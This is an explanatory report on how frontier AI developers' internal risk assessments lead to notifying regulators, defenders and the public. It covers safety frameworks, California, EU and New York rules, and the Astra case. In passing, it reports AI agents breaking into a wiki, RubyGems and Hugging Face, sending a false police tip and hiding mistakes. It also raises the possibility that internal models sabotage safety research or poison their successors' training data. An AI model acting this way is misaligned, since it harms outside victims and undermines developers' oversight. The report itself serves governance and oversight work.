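# How frontier AI developers' internal risk assessments lead to disclosure, government access and coordinated response

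## The chain from a developer's test result to outside action

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they monitor what their models do during training and use. A developer's internal risk assessment consists of these tests and its judgement of what the results mean for risk. Sometimes people outside the company need to know what the assessment found, because a government may have to prepare or because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser) may already have broken into another firm's systems. Laws, voluntary agreements and company policies, most of them only a few years old, govern how this information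 reaches them.

### Why the developer knows first

A new model runs on its developer's computers before anyone else can use it. The developer designs the tests, keeps the logs and employs the people who can read them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government. It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have the authority to inspect new aircraft technology themselves. As an example of the deficit's effects, it cites early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, which are large general-purpose models.

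*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the approach California took in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check on them.

Without independent checks, outsiders mostly learn what the developer chooses to tell them. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. According to The Business Times article *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said the episode did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. That may be a fair reading,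 but the public had no chance to dispute it until Reuters reported the episode.

Developers are not always the first to notice a problem, though. The owner of a system may detect an intrusion by an AI agent before the agent's developer does. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their own systems, especially in uses they did not foresee.

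### From test to publication

The chain begins when a developer gets a result from testing a model or monitoring one that is already running. Someone then judges what the result means. They may need to decide whether the test was sound, whether odd traffic in the logs reached another company's server, or whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or hold the model back. Next, the developer decides whether to notify particular outside parties, such as a regulator or a victim, and tells those it chooses. It may also give some of them access to the model, because a written description of an ability is hard to check and even harder to build defenses from. The recipients then respond. At some point, the developer or someone else publishes the result.

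In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure for handling and disclosing cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits). Any employee may flag a case, according to Gulf News in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Investigators establish what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the company should publish. They then assign the case to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case needs little more work and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, in which the company may have to notify a third party, have no fixed timetable.

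Whom to tell depends on what each party can do with the information. Regulators have legal powers over the developer. Government testers examine models themselves. In the United States, the testers work at a Commerce Department centre called CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), and in Britain they work at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) uses "defenders" to mean anyone able to reduce the harm that a capability could do. Its examples include an agency that can order tests of other companies' models to see whether the capability is more common than anyone thought, a computing provider that can refuse to host a model, and a firm that makes DNA to order and can screen its customers' requests. Rival developers can look for the same problem in their own systems. Victims of an intrusion need to know so that they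 can shut the intruder out and find what it accessed. The public, including researchers with no tie to the company, can hold all the other parties to account.

Governments, independent experts and other developers need not all get the same information. Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of training runs, while all three receive information about risk assessments, incidents and safeguards. Other developers would receive this information only if they contributed reports of their own.

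### Five dates

Five dates are enough to time any case.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Event or test result | An agent acts, or a test produces its result |
| Detection | Someone notices |
| Judgement | The developer settles what it means |
| Notification | The developer tells a particular outside party |
| Public disclosure | Anyone can learn of it |

A case can have several notification dates, such as one for the regulator and another for the victim. The steps can also happen out of order. If a journalist or a victim publishes first, public disclosure may come before the developer has assessed the case or even noticed it.

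The dates matter because a long delay can have different causes. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites two delays from 2026. Anthropic said that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but the second could be due to poor monitoring, a slow investigation or reluctance to tell, and the start and end dates alone do not show which. Developers can also disclose a problem long after they detect it. Financial Express, in *Self-generated prompts & deception*, lists one case of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI discovered on 25 May 2026 and another from 9 August. The company published both on 16 September, 114 and 38 days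 later.

The Next Web reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the European Union's code for general-purpose AI gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. That could mean when it detects the incident or when it judges the incident serious, and a developer that investigates slowly has a reason to prefer the second reading because it starts the deadline later. The reports go to authorities, not the public, so a developer can meet every deadline without the public hearing about the incident.

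### Abilities and incidents

An ability finding describes what a model can do. For example, in a test, a model wrote working attack code for a flaw that nobody had told it about. There is no victim yet, so the useful questions are who should prepare and how long they have. An incident is something a model has already done, so someone may have an intruder in their systems now.

OpenAI made a similar distinction in a post on X, which Gizmodo quoted in *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment Meltdowns*. The company wanted standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". A property in this sense may be a tendency, such as a habit of hiding mistakes. A tendency is not an ability, but in this chain it belongs with the ability findings because it describes the model rather than an event.

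US agencies' voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026 defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* in National Law Review. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the target of an ordinary cyber incident is a computer system. "Uninstructed" excludes actions provoked by an attacker, for instance through commands planted in a web page that the agent reads. The damage may be the same in either case, but the distinction affects where the developer should look for the cause.

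A single event can be both an incident and evidence of what a model can do, as when an agent escapes from a test and breaks into a real company's systems. A developer that treats it only as an incident may repair the damage without telling those who should be preparing for the next model with the same capability.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often treat as one activity. Information sharing is continuous, goes in all directions, usually happens before anything has gone wrong, and depends on trust. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a definition. Information then goes one way, from the company to an authority, generally because the law requires it. In incident response,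 the developer's own teams lead the work of containing the damage and recovering from it under time pressure.

Telling rivals about a break-in does not fulfil any duty a company has to tell the regulator. Filing a report does not contain the break-in either, and the Forum warns that a body able to receive reports may be unable to act on them. The Forum also fears that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a duty to report, and that broad definitions of what must be reported will bury serious reports under trivial ones. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have an interest in narrow duties, but its point about buried reports seems right.

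Ability findings fit this scheme poorly because no event has occurred that could trigger a report. The Forum handles them through voluntary sharing, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025 that covers "capabilities of concern" as well as vulnerabilities and threats. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator inside the US government that would receive ability findings by mandatory as well as voluntary routes and pass the important ones to defenders.

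### What software security lends, and where it stops fitting

O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process for handling security flaws in software. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser. Publishing it at once would help attackers before users have any defence, but keeping quiet would leave users exposed to whoever finds the flaw next. She therefore tells the maker privately, and the flaw becomes public only after the maker has had time to write a fix. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), such practices have a 30-year history.

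*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD): a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, the deployers who install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who helps the others work together. They all keep asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. The embargo, the period of secrecy before publication, gets harder to maintain as more parties join and the weeks pass. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

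The AI version of vulnerability disclosure keeps the private warning and the head start for defenders, but it has no patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, recorded doubts about whether a process that depends on secrecy until a patch exists could work for AI vulnerabilities, which may have no patch. A model's ability is even less like an ordinary bug. A model that finds holes in power-grid software for an attacker can find the same holes for the grid's engineers, and few people would want to remove that skill even if they knew how. Most of the repair has to happen in the programs that such a model could attack.

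The other difficulty is that rivals may develop the same ability. When a second person finds a software flaw, an installed patch still protects users, but one developer's safeguards do not protect anyone against another developer's model. O'Brien and colleagues write that while defenders prepare, hostile actors must either not know that the ability is available or be unable to get hold of a system that has it. A developer can guard its own model from theft, but it cannot stop other companies from training an equally capable one, which becomes cheaper as methods improve and hardware prices fall. Defenders therefore have only until another company releases such a model, and the developer probably does not know when that will be.

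A researcher who finds a flaw in another company's software can put pressure on the vendor, because the researcher can publish if the vendor stalls. When an AI developer finds a dangerous ability in its own model, the finder and the vendor are the same company, so no outsider can set a deadline by threatening to publish. Legal duties are attempts to create that pressure, as are the safety frameworks in which developers publish their thresholds and what follows when a model reaches them.

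The older practice still works, or nearly works, for some findings. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, is a fairly familiar kind of flaw, except that the same jailbreak may work on many companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass on such reports by default, so the finder has to contact each developer separately. When a model discovers flaws in other people's software, its developer is in the same position as any other finder. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers that case and allows the company, in certain circumstances, to inform bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent.

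### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkspur is training a model it has not announced. On 2 March, in an automated test, the model takes control of a simulated water plant in 6 of 20 attempts, which its predecessor never did. An engineer opens the results on 4 March. Her team spends nine days ruling out a leak of the answers and repeating the test on a fresh simulation, and on 13 March the head of safety concludes that the model has reached the company's threshold for cyberattack capability.

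Larkspur postpones the release and argues for a few days about whom to tell. On 17 March it notifies CAISSI, whose testers get access two days later and see 5 successes in 20. Through the Frontier Model Forum, it warns other developers that the ability has appeared, without saying how it trained the model. CISA brings in three makers of plant-control software, whose engineers use the model on a closed system to search their own code and find 11 flaws. Each flaw then goes through ordinary vulnerability disclosure, with a private report, a patch and installation at the plants.

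Larkspur plans to publish in July, when the last patch is due. In mid-May a rival announces a model with similar scores on public security tests. Waiting now protects much less, so Larkspur and CISA bring the date forward. On 26 May, 85 days after the test result and 70 days after the first notification, Larkspur releases a system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) that describes the water-plant test. Nine of the 11 flaws have patches, but some of the plants have not yet installed them.

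## Deciding when an internal finding must leave the company

Larkspur, the invented developer, opened its water-plant results on 4 March and first told someone outside the company on 17 March. At a real company, the safety framework governs much of what happens between those two steps. These frameworks are fairly detailed about who reads a test result and what safeguards follow, but much less detailed about when anyone outside the company should be told.

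### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the full internal procedure. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

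Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The panel considers the scores and other evidence, such as whether the test method was sound. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean bringing in outside experts to test the model by hand. If it finds that the model has crossed the threshold, it recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the panel's members and makes the final decision, and can do so without the panel. The board can reverse that decision. The panel has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly.

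OpenAI's framework uses two levels in each area of risk. A High capability makes an existing kind of threat significantly worse, while a Critical capability creates a new kind with no precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because someone could steal it, or it could do damage by itself, before release. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model.

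None of these steps involves telling a government. Under the framework, an OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the panel's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, but government officials have no such right.

### What the companies promise governments

OpenAI promises that it "will release information" about its results for "major deployments", including what it tested and why it decided to release the model. This commitment is firm, but OpenAI does not have to publish until launch. If it finds a dangerous ability during training and holds the model back for months, it can stay silent that whole time without breaking the promise. The framework is less firm about involving governments. For nuclear risk, for example, it lists stronger safeguards "in consultation with appropriate US government actors" as a potential response.

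OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices fit laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. When the law makes an incident reportable, OpenAI "will gather relevant information" and report it to the authorities by the deadline. In other cases it considers whether outreach "is advisable". This is a firm promise to report certain incidents, but OpenAI does not promise to tell a government when a model reaches the framework's top tier for cyber ability, even though that tier has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold.

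Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a promise to inform policymakers once its models could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make new chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic "will identify the most concerning specific threat pathways", write recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, and "share this content with policymakers". Officials could use this analysis to plan defences. However, the promise has no deadline and names no agency, and Anthropic could fulfil it without saying which model prompted the work or how that model scored.

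That wording comes from version 3.0, in force from February 2026. It also changed the older policy's commitment to pause, which *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes. Anthropic revised the weapons threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any unreleased ones it judges to pose significant additional risks. The advantage of a regular schedule over OpenAI's rule is that a developer cannot delay the report by delaying the launch, though a government may still have to wait months for the next report.

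In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share relevant information with government authorities if a model reached one of its thresholds and posed a material risk to public safety that safeguards had not dealt with. This is weaker than a promise to share, because the company could fail to do so without clearly breaking its word. The condition about safeguards probably matters more, though. A developer that trusts its own safeguards can conclude that it has nothing to report, even though another company may soon have a model with the same ability and no safeguards.

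The weakest wording is "may". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on the evidence before it, so the group would not break a commitment if it never did so.

Even "will" has uncertain legal force. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI has also named its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles statutory requirements in separate documents. The threshold commitments in these voluntary documents therefore seem to be backed mainly by the companies' reputations.

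### How firm the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers were at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one and 100% for an exemplary one, with a few steps in between. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

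| | Overall | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

Governance covers openness to outsiders as well as decision-making, audits, board oversight and company culture, so a company could do well on it while promising governments very little. Google DeepMind's overall score partly reflects its heavier use of discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The last row seems most useful to a government that wants firmer promises, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score almost four times the median. That would make it hard for the industry to argue that better commitments are impractical.

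The scores rate companies' documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (equivalent to a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The standard was also deliberately high, since the other industries have had decades to develop their practices. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3.0 has since replaced.

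### Astra, from suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in its model Astra. This was the first time it had to apply the Critical threshold to a model. The company said it had reached this conclusion "last night", based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments, so the public heard within about a day.

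| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided or did | What it told outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Could not rule out the Critical level; paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | The level in question, the pause and the new controls, but no test scores |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | The hold, an earlier two-week pause in some training, new monitoring rules and a plan to revise the framework |
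| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Test results, remaining risks and limits on access to the strongest cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Began the rollout | The model was now available to its first users |

The two-week pause was a response to both the Astra finding and an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for slowing down. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

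OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the evidence behind the declaration of 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attack code for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on material from the test, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

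OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who could fix them, but other defenders got less information. They had 27 days' notice that a model called Astra might be able to attack well-defended systems, but the details came only two days before the rollout began. Even on 1 September, OpenAI would not give a time frame for the broadly available version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company may have had good reasons to withhold details in August, when its tests were preliminary and its safeguards unfinished. But a security team would still have found it hard to decide, from the phrase "cannot rule out", whether to bring forward a year's repairs.

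It is also unclear when governments learned of the finding. In its 7 August post, OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model, but it gave no date for any private notice to governments. OpenAI's framework did not require such notice.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it appears not to have done so. On 18 August 2026 it still described a revision as future work, and it mentioned no new version when it declared Astra Critical two weeks later. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include one either. OpenAI did explain which safeguards it had added and how some of them performed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders had no updated standard for judging whether 91.5% was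 enough.

### Why tell before acting

OpenAI told the public about Astra while the company was still unsure, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that reporting this early should be a rule. It recommends setting the threshold for reporting an ability well below the one at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The paper considers a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, in which technical teams report to the project's leaders. A private company that reports to a government has more to lose from a leak or a false alarm, so the argument needs testing again for that case.

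Suppose a test suggests that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer thinks the finding is real with probability p. If the developer stays silent and the finding is real, defenders lose time, which causes harm L. If it tells officials and the finding is wrong, they waste effort and the company embarrasses itself, which causes harm F. The expected harm is p × L from silence and (1 − p) × F from telling, so telling causes less expected harm when p is greater than F/(F + L). If a late warning causes 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%.

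These numbers, and all those that follow, are illustrative, because nobody has measured F or L. They show why a developer might report a finding it believes is probably wrong. Suppose a developer has 100 findings, each with a 10% chance of being real. If it reports them all, it will raise about 90 false alarms, with a total harm of 90F. If it reports none, about 10 warnings will come late, with a total harm of 200F.

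The same formula works for acting. Suppose that delaying a release needlessly does 10F of harm, and that releasing a dangerous model without enough safeguards does 30F. The developer should then delay once the probability passes 10/40, or 25%. Between 5% and 25%, it should tell someone and carry on. This gap exists because a mistaken notice does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, whereas a mistaken delay does a lot. The gap would shrink or disappear for an action that does little harm when mistaken. Under OpenAI's monitoring rule, for example, when a top-priority alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI acts on weak evidence here because stopping one job for an afternoon does little harm.

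Anthropic has also told the public about a risk before concluding that a model had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had committed to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

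### What could go wrong with early notices

Officials who receive nine false alarms for every real one may stop reading the warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that trivial reports will bury serious ones applies here too. Under the formula, if recipients act on only half the notices, a warning prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold for notifying them rises from 5% to 9%. If they act on one in ten, it rises to 33%, above the 25% at which the developer should delay the release.

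Developers can reduce the problem by marking a notice as unconfirmed, stating how likely they think the finding is to be true, and withdrawing the notice promptly if the finding turns out to be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes separating routine reports from urgent ones, modeled on CRITIC, a US government system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An official who gets a routine summary each quarter and an urgent message perhaps twice a year is more likely to open the urgent one.

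A leak can do harm even when the finding is real, because rivals and attackers learn that the ability is within reach. If that risk adds an expected loss of 2F to every notice, the threshold rises to 3/21, or about 14%. The developer can limit this loss by sending a few named officials a short description of the ability, the developer's confidence in the finding and when it might release the model. It can withhold the attack code and the training method until someone needs them. Defenders who need to fix particular software will eventually need more detail, so the risk of a leak grows as the response proceeds.

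The commercial objection is that a notice could reveal an unannounced product, alarm investors or invite officials to delay a launch. These losses to the company are real, but some are gains for its competitors and so matter less to the public. They also make the developer a poor judge of when to give notice. Suppose a false alarm does harm F, all of it to the developer, and a late warning does harm 20F, of which the developer bears only a tenth because most falls on hospitals, utilities and other people's customers. The developer's own threshold for giving notice is then F/(F + 2F), or 33%, while the public's is about 5%. The developer would stay silent about a finding with a 30% chance of being real. A voluntary promise does little to close that gap if the company can choose its own probability estimate.

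Any rule based on a percentage is weak because one engineer may put a risk at 4% and another may put the same risk at 15%. A rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is hardly better. If every test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, a cautious developer can almost never rule anything out, and a less cautious one can always say that it has. A workable rule would start from an event that leaves a record. OpenAI's framework already has two suitable events: a score that passes its indicative threshold and a request by the Safety Advisory Group for a deep dive. The company could promise to notify a named agency within, say, three days of either one, unless it had shown by then that the result came from a faulty test. It would still decide what the finding meant, but an auditor could check whether it had met the deadline by comparing the date in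 the group's records with the date of the notice.

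## Reporting risk assessments to regulators and the public

The laws on frontier AI tie reporting deadlines to events that are easy to date, such as a model's release or the end of a quarter, and require developers to report some of their risk assessments even when nothing has gone wrong. However, a model can become dangerous at a time when no report is due.

### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It covers any company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

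The law covers assessments of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model step by step does not obviously fit any of these descriptions. A developer that finds a serious cyber ability in its model could therefore argue that part of the finding is outside the law.

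A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages risk from its own use of its models. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The basic report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information is enough. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A staged release to ten chosen customers therefore requires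 a report, but giving a government tester access to evaluate the model does not.

The remaining report is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of a large developer's models. The developer must send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services whether or not it releases a model. Summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office in writing. The law does not require the Office to agree to the schedule.

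The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Late amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. SB 53 requires the Office to review developers' incident reports and produce an anonymised annual account of them, and it expressly allows the state to share those reports with the federal government. None of these provisions mentions the internal-use summaries. The Office may well read the summaries closely, but a developer could fully meet its duty even if nobody there acted on what it sent.

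Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. It covers missing or non-compliant documents, false statements and breaches of the developer's own framework, though a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not face this fine.

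### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do large-scale harm across the Union, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model exceeds the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan in advance how much computing power a large training run will use, so the notice should normally be due before training ends. The notice has to show that the model exceeds the threshold, which the developer can do without sending any test results.

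Developers record the test results in the Model Report required by the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so the Code's reporting timetable did not apply to it, but the Act still required it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

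A signatory must give its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the European market. The Code allows the full report to arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without undue delay. The developer may have been using the model for months by then, and the report must also describe that use, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (the Code, quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

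Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public release reports with the EU's, which go directly to regulators. The EU's Code asks signatories to publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk. EU regulators may therefore receive more detail than the public in California does, but outside researchers can read and criticise California's reports.

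### New York and the federal gap

New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it resembles California's law much more closely than the earlier version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Charnock and colleagues list New York's law among those that require private periodic reports.

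The Act covers developers that make their frontier models available in New York. It exempts companies that only build applications on somebody else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It will share enforcement against large developers with the state's Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The office can also make rules, which may be the most important difference from California, because SB 53 lets each developer decide how much detail a summary contains.

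| | California | European Union | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Before release | Summaries of risk from internal use | Notice that the model meets the threshold | Private periodic reports |
| At release | Transparency report | Model Report, for signatories of the Code | Transparency report |
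| Main recipient before release | Office of Emergency Services | European Commission | Department of Financial Services |
| What the public gets | Framework and transparency report | Summaries where needed | Framework and transparency report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

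The New York penalties are those that Governor Hochul announced in December 2025. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, so a company that wanted to stay silent for commercial reasons would risk a far larger fine under EU law than under California law. These amounts are maximums, however, and a regulator has to discover the omission before it can impose a fine.

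The United States briefly required AI developers to report to the federal government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to require reports on very large models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of safety tests. The order covered companies that were developing such models or intended to, so the government could learn about models before their release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

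Congress has not replaced the state reporting requirements with a federal law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October 2026. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. It would also override some state laws, including California's. Frontier safety bills were still proposals in mid-November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. If Congress does act, the state reports might disappear before anyone has learned much from them.

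### What happens inside the company first

Frontier models can do damage before release because the developer's own staff use them, so a rule based on release fits them less well than it fits products that can only hurt their customers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company as saying that the public needs to understand how such systems drive research inside the labs, as well as hear about particular risks and incidents.

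A model that helps with research often has access that no customer would get. It may edit training code, generate data for the next model or run the tests that decide whether that model is safe. If it has goals its developer did not intend, or if an attacker has tampered with it, it could plant a vulnerability in the code, distort safety research or poison its successor's training data. The flaw might then reach the public in a later model whose tests looked fine. Someone could also steal the model, or an insider could use it for purposes the company never approved.

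Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, such as AI research, model evaluations or maintaining core systems, even if customers can also use it. This seems better than the more common definition, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. Under the common definition, a model would stop counting as internally deployed once it was released, even if the developer still used it to write training code.

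### A calendar for one model

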